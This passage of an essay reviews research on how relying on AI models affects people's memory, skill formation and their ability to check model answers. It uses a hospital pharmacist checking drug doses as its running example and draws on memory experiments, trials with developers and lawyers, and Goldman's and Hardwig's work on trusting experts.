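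In the second experiment, people knew that a memory test was coming, and those who looked back more still remembered less. In the third, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test could almost completely offset the harm to their memory. So people can rely fully on an external aid and still learn, but knowing about a test isn't always enough. Perhaps people who choose how much to offload are also choosing how much to learn, while people who are forced to offload can put the effort they save into memorising, but the experiments weren't designed to test this.

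This seems to conflict with Sparrow's second experiment, where an instruction to remember made no difference. But those participants could have taken the instruction to mean that they should be able to produce the statements when asked, and some believed the computer would have a copy. People who expect a list also know that a memory test is coming, but they have no reason to think they will have to take it without the list.

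Forgetting can also be useful. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirms an earlier finding that people learn new material better after saving what they learned before. In one of its three experiments, they also remembered less of what they had saved. Forgetting the saved material may make it easier to learn the new material, but whether that helps depends on which of the two they will need.

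### From word lists to professional knowledge

In these tasks, people learn considerably less of what they expect to find again, provided they trust the store. The loss is large when they must recall the material but small when they only have to recognise it. They tend to remember the gist, sometimes along with plausible details that weren't in the original. Nearly everyone does better with the list than without it. In the first three rounds, people who had their lists usually recalled well over 90 percent of the words, and the loss appeared only when the list was missing.

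A list of words is a poor model of what a pharmacist knows. Participants saw each word once, for a few seconds, and took the test within minutes. The words had no use beyond the experiment. A pharmacist works with the same drugs for years, knows why kidney function matters for some of them, and sees what happens to patients. That knowledge has far more structure than even a themed list, which might protect it. On the other hand, a pharmacist who asks a model every time may miss hundreds of chances to learn a dose, compared with a participant's single chance to learn each word.

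A model is also a different kind of store from the sheet of paper. The sheet held what the student had copied onto it a minute earlier, but a model often supplies information that its user has never seen. The user may read that information and act on it without having tried to learn it.

The experiments also tested only how well people learn new material, since Sparrow's trivia and the Waterloo word lists were new to the participants. The results give some reason to worry about a trainee who has used a model from the first day, but they can't show whether a pharmacist who learned the dosing rules ten years ago will forget them after a year of asking a model instead.

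## What regular AI use does to professional knowledge

To find out how AI affects what professionals know, researchers have to test people without AI after they have worked with it for a while, and compare them with people who worked without it. Many studies of AI at work measure only the quality of what people produce while using it.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what a person produces with AI from what the same person can do unaided. If K₀ is someone's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, the change is:

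$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

ΔK is negative for a pharmacist who knew the dosing rules and has forgotten some of them. It is positive for a trainee who picks up a few of the rules while using the model, but that trainee might have learned far more from the handbook. Testing the trainee before and after would show only an improvement. Researchers can detect what the trainee didn't learn only by comparing the trainee with similar people who didn't use the model. The same person can be an expert in one subject and a learner in another, like a developer with ten years' experience who is new to a programming tool that came out last month.

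The quality of someone's work with AI is a poor guide to their ability without it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without it, then 17 percent lower on an exam taken without AI.

### Developers learning a new library

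In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 software developers, who had to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. The researchers randomly chose half of them to get a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request.

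All the developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and retrieving records and dealing with any that were missing. They then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Cohen's d was 0.74, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people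 without AI ran out of time.

The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a web search. The quiz therefore tested skills that a person needs to check code, so the result is more relevant to oversight than a test of recall would be. The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code, although the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown. Their explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors, including errors in using Trio, and learned from fixing them.

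Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
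| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the developers who had no AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The researchers randomised only access to the assistant, and the developers chose how to use it, so this difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Better or more curious developers may ask better questions. The groups are also tiny. The most striking comparison is between four people who had the assistant write the code and stopped there and two who went on to ask about it.

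Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives good evidence that people learn less about a new tool when an assistant is there to do the work. Developers without AI scored higher on the quiz on average at every level of experience, including those who had been programming for seven years or more. But no one lost anything they had known before. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last, or whether the AI group would catch up after a month of working with Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because their users spend less time working out what to ask.

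Arranging the comparison was difficult. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a clearer warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules.

### How much of the thinking people keep

If the loss comes from letting the tool do the thinking, people should learn less when help is easier to get. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* by varying the penalty for using help. They randomly assigned 124 people to three groups and gave them puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked unaided at the start and again at the end. During the 20 minutes in between, one group of 42 had no help, while people in the other two groups could press a button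 that revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint deducted 0.1 points in one of these groups and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was simulated and always right, so nobody had to check it.

All three groups improved. By the final round, people who had no help were placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for those with expensive hints and 1.32 more for those with cheap ones. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. Even on a one-tailed test, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between cheap hints and no help almost one time in ten. The difference in time per puzzle was clearer. In the final round, people who had had cheap hints were just as accurate as those who had had none, but they spent 112 seconds on each puzzle instead of 92.

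Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for hints performed worse in the final round than people who never asked, at 3.42 correct objects per minute against 3.86. This comparison isn't randomised. The people who never asked include 33 who could have, and they may have been more confident or better at puzzles. After adjusting for people's starting ability, the researchers found no link between learning and the number of hints someone requested. People did learn slightly more if they spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle before asking for help, but this link was only just statistically significant, and people had again chosen how to behave.

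In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI and instead looked for three traces it might leave in people's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after an error.

Most of these users hadn't reached the finals of either of two elite competitions where contestants work under supervision and without AI. Among these non-finalists, those whose practice showed stronger traces of AI after ChatGPT's release gained less in the site's skill rating. Traces one standard deviation stronger went with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 percent of the average gain. Among finalists, the link was smaller and could have been chance. Finalists who had taken up competitive programming after AI coding tools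 arrived even tended to score higher at the university competition if their practice had shifted further toward AI, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

In Yao's interpretation, the same tool can replace practice or support it, and the qualifying rounds remove those who used it as a replacement. A pharmacist, for example, would be supporting practice by asking the model why the kidneys matter for a drug, and replacing it by copying out the dose it gives.

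The Codeforces study is not randomised, and its measures are indirect. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, which Yao tries to account for with further tests. The rating comes from contests that people enter from home, where they could also have used AI. The rating measures standing relative to other users, so it can show that some people fell behind but not that they forgot anything. Yao explicitly uses "erosion" to mean skill failing to form, not the decay of skill already acquired.

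### Beginners who kept what they learned

Some beginners who have used an AI tool work better than they did before, even when the tool is unavailable. In the best-known case, a customer-support centre introduced an assistant that suggested replies to staff during chats (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025, *Generative AI at work*). Staff resolved about 15 percent more problems with it, and new and less skilled workers gained most. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

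The company gave workers the assistant at different times, so researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting, but the order was not randomised. Handling chats faster also doesn't show that workers can recognise a wrong suggestion. And the benefit may not extend to other jobs. Yao cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool put in less effort, deferred to it and stopped improving.

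Randomised trials also disagree. According to Midwest Frontier AI, four law professors at the University of Minnesota divided about 100 second- and third-year students into two groups, one that had AI from the start and one that could use it only as a final editor. The researchers suspected that students who used AI to compile the legal materials would struggle when they later had to apply the rules on their own. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that these students instead did better, even when they no longer had AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the long-term effects are unknown.

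Fan reviews two further sets of trials with opposite results. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an assistant and found that it raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. Liu and colleagues, in several trials with 1,222 people, found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, the effect depended on what people asked for, with the lasting gains mainly among those who had the assistant explain concepts and the harm mainly among those who requested solutions.

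That agrees with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, and the agreement across tasks makes it more credible. But in both cases, good learners may have chosen to ask for explanations and would have done well anyway. According to Fan, researchers have randomly assigned whether people had AI and what kind of help it gave, but none of the studies randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves.

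### Experienced professionals

The trial closest to the pharmacist's situation followed patent lawyers for three months. The MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers recruited 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, randomly gave 90 an AI writing tool, and had the other 43 work without one (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Other lawyers marked all the work without knowing which group it came from. The drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

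At the end of the trial, the lawyers had to correct a patent application without AI. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the trial, the researchers had used AI to generate this application, and it contained many errors of substance and style. The task therefore closely resembled checking a model's output. If three months of AI use had weakened the lawyers' ability to do this, those who had used the tool should have done worse than those who had not.

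Once the AI tool was off, lawyers who had used it did better on average than those who had not, by 0.32 standard deviations, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). The gain came from lawyers with at least seven years' experience, who scored 0.45 higher than comparable lawyers who had not used the tool. Junior lawyers had improved most while the tool was on, but showed no average gain once it was off. More of them did well, and more did badly, than juniors in the other group. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, and that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn such help into lasting skill. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor said that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence".

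Only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of them in the group without AI, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain or loss among juniors. The result for senior lawyers is more reliable. About a third of each group dropped out before the final test, which makes it less likely that uneven dropout explains the difference. Google paid for the trial, built the tool and was a client of the firms, and the trial lasted only three months. Even so, it was a randomised comparison of professionals doing realistic work, and it is evidence against the idea that regular AI use quickly erodes an expert's ability to find errors.

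The strongest evidence for such erosion comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Yao reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after. Scientific American presents the study as a sign of how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities.

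The comparison covers 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 648 after, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the fall in adenoma detection. But there was no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The patients were also different people in the two periods. After the AI was introduced, some patients were examined with it and others without, and they were not assigned at random. If patients at higher risk tended to get the AI, there would have been fewer adenomas to find among the rest.

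The clinics were also busier in the second period, and hurried or tired doctors miss more. A further 734 examinations with AI brought that period's total to nearly 1,400. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the workload would explain this at least as well as a loss of skill too large for the tool to make up for.

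If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, or they may have got used to the AI pointing them out and stopped searching as hard. In the second case they would still have the knowledge, and a few weeks of working without the AI might restore the old habit. The study didn't test whether the doctors could recognise adenomas in pictures, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Only a loss of the ability to recognise adenomas would support the claim that people lose knowledge by delegating to AI.

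The evidence that AI use can stop people from learning something new is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget what they know. For the hospital pharmacy, trainees are the more immediate worry. A pharmacist who has used the dosing rules for ten years has probably not forgotten them after a few months with a model, but none of these studies lasted long enough, or tested the right kind of knowledge, to show what happens after several years.

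### When everyone asks the same model

A pharmacy could in principle cope when one member of staff forgets a dose, because a colleague may still know it, but this depends on people knowing different things. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Fügener and colleagues found through experiments and a simulation that advice from an AI system made people's answers more alike. As Yao summarises the results, each person became more accurate, but people lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. Groups who had worked with AI were far less effective than groups who had not.

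It may seem odd that a group can get worse while every member gets better. Imagine three pharmacists who each answer 80 percent of dosing questions correctly without help, and who make their mistakes independently. If they vote, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If all three pharmacists adopt the answer of a model that is right 85 percent of the time, each improves from 80 to 85 percent, but the group drops from 90 to 85 because it is now right only when the model is.

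With a better model, one that is right 95 percent of the time, copying would be more accurate than the vote. But the group would still lose some of its ability to notice mistakes. When the three pharmacists worked independently, they would all be wrong on the same question only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so on nearly every question at least one of them had the right dose and could object. If they all copy the model, they make fewer errors than any one of them used to, but on the 5 percent of questions the model gets wrong, nobody has the right dose and can catch the error.

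These figures exaggerate the contrast. Pharmacists who trained at the same school and use the same handbook will share some mistakes, and the one who is right may not speak up or persuade the others. People also don't copy a model on every question. A language model can give different answers to the same question, which the systems of 2021 typically did not. If two pharmacists ask separately, get different doses and compare them, they will know that at least one is wrong. But when the error comes from something missing or out of date in the model's training, both are likely to get the same wrong dose, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

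People can also stop using the knowledge they still have that their colleagues lack. If a kidney doctor and a pharmacist both ask the model about a dose first and adopt its answer, the doctor may never mention a patient who fell ill on that dose. Over time, people may also stop acquiring such knowledge from each other. The Signal cites a survey of more than 1,600 salaried workers in the United States in which over a third said that knowledge now passes between people mainly through AI, and some of Anthropic's engineers ask Claude before they ask a colleague. Survey answers are weak evidence of how knowledge spreads, but if they are accurate, colleagues who might once have disagreed increasingly rely on the same source.

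Hiring could reduce the variety further. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) echoes the concern Bainbridge reported about automated plants. It argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and that firms now hire fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. It also argues that AI narrows the range of people's ideas. If so, as a pharmacy's older staff retire, their replacements may have learned much of what they know from the same model. A second pharmacist's check of a dose would then add little to the first.

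## How much a person must know to check an answer

The second step of the argument is that catching a model's errors takes some of the knowledge people lose by relying on it. This is true of only some ways of checking. For example, a pharmacist who never learned a dose can still catch a wrong one by checking the handbook.

### Five ways of checking

Checking an answer against a source takes the least knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist has to know which handbook to trust, find the drug in it and judge whether the entry fits the patient, since a table for adults doesn't apply to a two-year-old. In Wegner's terms, the pharmacist knows the label and the location but not the item. The source must also be independent of the model, so asking the same model whether it is sure doesn't count.

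To test an answer, a person needs some idea of what a good result looks like. A programmer can see that code written by a model crashes without understanding the code. But somebody has to choose the test cases, and code that passes them all can still fail on one that nobody thought of. Pharmacists can test some doses by measuring the level of the drug in the patient's blood, but only after the patient has taken it.

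Checking an answer by redoing the work takes the most knowledge. It catches many kinds of error, but a person who redoes everything saves no effort by asking the model. Some parts of an answer are easy to redo. For example, redoing the part Claude got wrong about meropenem needed only a calculator.

People judge whether an answer is plausible by comparing it with what they remember. This takes seconds, so a busy person can do it for every answer, and it often decides whether they do any of the other checks. A rough memory is enough to catch large errors. Someone who remembers that a drug comes in doses of a few hundred milligrams will question five grams, but may well accept 500 milligrams when the correct dose is 250. Errors in doses for kidney patients can be hard to notice, because a dose that is too high for them may be normal for everyone else and so look familiar.

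To find omissions, the pharmacist has to start from the patient instead of the answer, and needs some idea, from memory or a checklist, of what a complete answer would include. In the word-list experiments, recognition suffered much less than recall. This is mildly reassuring about people's ability to judge whether an answer is plausible, but not about their ability to notice what it omits.

### The drug that isn't on the list

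In a simpler version of the pharmacist's question, three of the patient's twelve drugs (A, B and C) need a lower dose. The model's output lists A, B and D, so it contains one false alarm (D) and one omission (C).

The pharmacist can find the false alarm by looking up the three drugs the model named, because the handbook's entry for D will show that it needs no change. Finding C could take up to nine more look-ups, and will take five on average if the pharmacist checks the remaining drugs in random order. But they don't know how many drugs the model missed, so they can't safely stop when they find C. They have to look up all twelve, as they would have without the model.

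Memory shortens the search. Suppose the kidneys clear five of the twelve drugs: A, B, C and two whose doses are fine.

| What the pharmacist remembers | Look-ups for the drugs the model named | Look-ups for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about these drugs | 3 | 9 |
| Which drugs the kidneys clear | 3 | 3 |
| That C needs a lower dose in kidney patients | 3 | 1 |

The pharmacist in the middle row has forgotten every dose but still does the whole check in half the time. They remember a set of labels for where a problem could be. Recall therefore matters most for noticing omissions, and the checker doesn't need to recall the details.

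A printed list of the drugs that the kidneys clear would work just as well here, because the question was about kidneys from the start. An omission is harder to catch when it concerns something nobody asked about. For example, two of the twelve drugs may be dangerous together. Twelve drugs make 66 pairs, which software can check but hardly anyone would look up by hand. Someone still has to think of checking for interactions, or have set up the software to do it.

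So the second step of the argument is weak when a statement is wrong and the pharmacist has decided to look it up. It is much stronger for omissions and for the pharmacist's quick judgement about what to look up.

### How many errors get through

The harm from a weaker checker also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of answers that the person checks, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of errors they catch when they do check. The share of answers left wrong is:

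$$r = e(1 - cd)$$

If the pharmacist checks all 1,000 answers, *c* is 1. When the model is wrong 5 percent of the time and the pharmacist detects 80 percent of errors, the pharmacist catches 40 of the 50 wrong answers and misses 10, or 1 percent of all answers. When a newer model is wrong 2 percent of the time and the pharmacist detects only 50 percent of errors, 10 of the 20 wrong answers still get through. If detection falls to 30 percent, 14 get through, and patients are worse off than they were with the older model and 80 percent detection.

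Checking fewer answers has a similar effect. If the pharmacist who catches 80 percent of errors checks only half of the first model's answers, 30 wrong answers in 1,000 get through instead of 10.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- All errors count the same. A harmless slip and a fatal overdose each add one to the total.
- Wrong answers are as likely to get a check as right ones. If the pharmacist checks the answers that look odd, *c* should be the share of *wrong* answers they check, which depends on their sense of what is plausible.
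- The pharmacist corrects every error they catch and never spoils a right answer.
- The three quantities don't affect one another. In practice, people may check a better model less often, and the errors it still makes may be harder to see.

A single detection rate also hides any difference between how often wrong statements and omissions are caught. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are wrong doses and 20 are omissions, and that the pharmacist catches 90 percent of the wrong doses but only 20 percent of the omissions. The pharmacist then misses 19 errors, 16 of which are omissions. A pharmacy that measured detection only by planting wrong doses would estimate the rate at 90 percent, although the pharmacist catches only 62 percent of all the errors.

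### Lists that someone has altered

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested whether people notice when someone tampers with their notes. In the first of three experiments, 72 students heard lists of about twenty unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went off for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. They then got the file back, wrote down the words they had heard, and rated how sure they were of each. On the fourth list, a researcher added a word to the file during the 30 seconds.

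Every student wrote down the extra word. When it was in the middle of the list, they were on average 79 percent confident that they had heard it, compared with 89 percent for genuine words. When it was at the top, their average confidence was 46 percent. Students didn't always believe in the word they had written down, and 19 of the 72 gave it a confidence of zero. But when the researchers said they might have added a word and asked students to pick it out, only 28 percent chose correctly if it was in the middle and 53 percent if it was at the top. Guessing would have succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

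The third experiment, with 120 students, shows how much the file itself contributed. When they could see the file, 78 percent said that the extra word had been on the list. In a later test without the file, students accepted only 4 percent of words that were new to them. The extra word had been just as new, but it appeared in a file that had always been right. Nearly half the students still said in the later test that the extra word had been on the list, so the tampering had altered many students' own memory.

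Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, looked for conditions that make people more careful. In two experiments, the researchers admitted to participants after the fourth list that they had added a word, then added another to the fifth. In a third, they told half the participants to expect no list at the test, then gave them their list anyway. The table compares the added word with a genuine word from the same list.

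| Participants | Accepted the added word | Accepted the genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before learning of the tampering | 94% | 100% |
| Experiment 1, after learning of it | 72% | 100% |
| Experiment 2, before learning of the tampering | 78% | 93% |
| Experiment 2, after learning of it | 41% | 90% |
| Experiment 3, expected to have the list | 66% | 94% |
| Experiment 3, didn't expect to have it | 44% | 91% |

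The fall from 78 to 41 percent overstates the effect of the notice. A comparison group that was never told about the tampering accepted the added word 65 percent of the time on the fourth list and 58 percent on the fifth, so the fairer comparison is between 41 and 58 percent. The first experiment also had only 32 participants, and some may have got into the habit of answering yes because nearly every word they saw was genuine.

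Knowing that the store was unreliable helped people catch the added word and hardly affected their acceptance of the genuine word. They seem to have become better at telling the two apart, which is more useful than doubting everything. Some people, though, caught the added word by being strict in general. In the second experiment, those who rejected it on the fourth list had accepted only 80 percent of the genuine words on the first three lists, against 93 percent for everyone else. A pharmacist who checked a model's answers this way would reject a fair number of correct doses.

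The third experiment comes closest to directly testing the argument's second step. People who expected to depend on their memory presumably tried harder to learn the words, and they were clearly better at rejecting the one that didn't belong. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so the difference isn't just due to some people having better memories. But Pereira and colleagues point out that people may also have become suspicious when they were given a list they had been told to do without. Even so, 44 percent accepted the added word.

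These experiments differ from the pharmacy in ways that could make errors either easier or harder to detect. The students had typed the list themselves no more than about a minute earlier, which should have made tampering easy to spot. But they had no handbook to consult, and the words meant nothing, so an added word couldn't be absurd in the way a dose can. All six experiments only added words, so they provide no evidence on whether people notice omissions.

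### Judging the source instead of the answer

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes judging the answer and judging its source as the two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. It calls judging the answer extremely unpromising for a layperson, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

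Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to rely on experts and sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can have good reason to believe a claim without evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has that evidence. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how a given number in it was obtained. If each had insisted on checking everything, nobody could have done the experiment.

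This defends the pharmacist who relies on a kidney specialist, but it is a problem for oversight. On Hardwig's account, a layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is sound. He says that if he suspected his doctor of incompetence, he would generally "have to know what doctors know" to confirm it. He could ask other doctors, but then he would be relying on them. A pharmacist who has lost the relevant knowledge is in the same position with the model, even though the hospital relies on the pharmacist to make the final decision.

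Hardwig also holds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. The pharmacist can follow the chain back to the people who wrote a dosing protocol if the model writes from a copy the pharmacist can open, but not if it writes from what it absorbed in training. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Hardwig's point about dependence and proposes that AI agents should earn trust through demonstrable competence, falsifiability and good intellectual conduct, with technical systems that record where information came from. Those records would restore part of the chain, although someone would still have to follow it.

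### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig is too pessimistic. He argues that a novice with no opinion they would trust on a subject may still have evidence about which of two disagreeing experts to believe. This evidence can come from the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records. A pharmacist would be in the novice's position if the model gave one dose and a colleague gave another.

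Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. A novice can rarely follow an expert's whole argument, but when two experts debate, the novice may notice that one answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of expertise. He is much more wary of quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

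Fluency is almost no evidence that a language model's answer is right, since its wrong answers are usually just as fluent. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. He adds that they lack accessible reasoning, though this is less true of models that write out their working. But the working may not help. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it encourages people to see the model as a superior thinker and defer to it. The working is most useful where it contains a step the reader can check, such as a division that a pharmacist can redo.

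**Agreement.** Ten followers who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's word, and Goldman shows why with probabilities. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that one source asserts it, and *Y* the event that another does. The novice should multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

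The left-hand fraction measures how much evidence the first source provides, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the second source adds. If the second source is just as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. The sources don't have to be entirely independent, but the second must have some chance of being right when the first is wrong.

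Suppose the pharmacist thinks it equally likely that drug C does or doesn't need a change, and asks a model that gets such questions right 90 percent of the time. If the model answers yes, the odds that the drug needs a change become 9 to 1. A second yes from an equally accurate, independent model would raise them to 81 to 1. But if the second model agrees with the first 95 percent of the time when the first is right and 60 percent of the time when the first is wrong, the odds rise only to about 14 to 1.

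Different models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. So better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is more likely to share them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also share confident errors, though one of its comparisons had only 12 shared errors and wasn't statistically significant.

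Disagreement among the models is more informative. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, so the vote was wrong on about 14 percent even though some model had the right answer. Someone who compared the answers would have seen a conflict on each of those questions and known to look up the answer. Comparing sources is also the only one of Goldman's methods that helps much with omissions. The other four help a novice decide whether to believe a claim, whereas a second list that includes drug C supplies the missing claim.

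Goldman treats appraisals such as degrees and licences as indirect agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners accept. The equivalents for a model are its exam scores and independent evaluations, which can be very helpful in choosing a source. A pharmacist who had read Hambrick and colleagues' comparison of chatbots would have known which one to prefer without knowing any doses. But the results don't show which of a model's future answers will be wrong. They also apply only to the versions the researchers tested, and a developer may replace a model within months.

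**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid an expert, even if they can't follow the research. A model isn't paid to recommend a particular dose. Its developer has an interest in pleasing users, but that applies to every answer, so it gives the pharmacist no reason to doubt one more than another. A model may have learned from the company-funded studies and repeat their conclusions without mentioning who paid for them. Goldman warns that a bias shared across a whole field is especially hard for novices to detect, because the experts they might ask for a second opinion have it too.

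Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check this record, even though it seems to take expertise to tell whether an expert was right. A claim that only experts can assess at one time ("esoteric") may become one that novices can assess later ("exoteric"). Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Likewise, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

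Users can check some of a model's work by its results. They can see whether a program runs, and after enough programs they have a fair idea of what the model can do. It is much harder to judge a drug dose by its outcome, because patients can recover after a wrong dose or deteriorate after a right one. One pharmacist will rarely see enough clear outcomes to learn anything, so other people have to build a record by comparing many of the model's answers with a trusted reference. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) describes a view that trust in AI should rest on this kind of evidence that a system gives correct results in the relevant field. Even with a good record, users can only estimate how often the model is wrong, and can't tell from the record which answer is wrong.

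### Deferring without giving up the check

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a system known to be reliable should replace the user's own reasons instead of being weighed against them, because mixing in a less reliable opinion lowers accuracy. On this view, if a model's record is better than the pharmacist's, the pharmacist should stop second-guessing it. An overseer who followed this rule would never overrule the model, so they would not be a safeguard against its errors.

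Lange argues that a system's output should count as one strong reason among others. Users should defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, but hold back or think again when the question lies outside the area for which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account. Lange expects this to keep users mentally engaged and so protect their expertise, but his argument is philosophical and he doesn't test it.

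A pharmacist who has forgotten the dosing rules could still deal with most of these situations, given good information about the model and a second source to compare it with. But to have reasons of their own, the pharmacist needs knowledge of the patient, which they may well have, and enough knowledge of the subject to see that a fact matters. They may know that the patient has had diarrhoea for three days but never mention it to the model, because they no longer remember that losing fluid can make weak kidneys worse.

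## Knowing when to trust the model and when to check

A busy pharmacist checks some of the model's doses in a handbook and accepts the rest. The choice depends on what the pharmacist believes about their own knowledge ("I would notice if this were wrong") and about the model ("it usually gets this drug right"). Both beliefs are part of the pharmacist's directory and can be mistaken, just as members of a human group can be mistaken about who the expert is. A pharmacist who overrates their own knowledge or the model's will accept some doses they should have checked.

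### Mistaking the source's knowledge for one's own

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which some participants looked up answers online and others relied on memory. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on other subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even though what they had found didn't help with the new questions. For example, people who had just looked up the phases of the moon rated themselves higher on American history.

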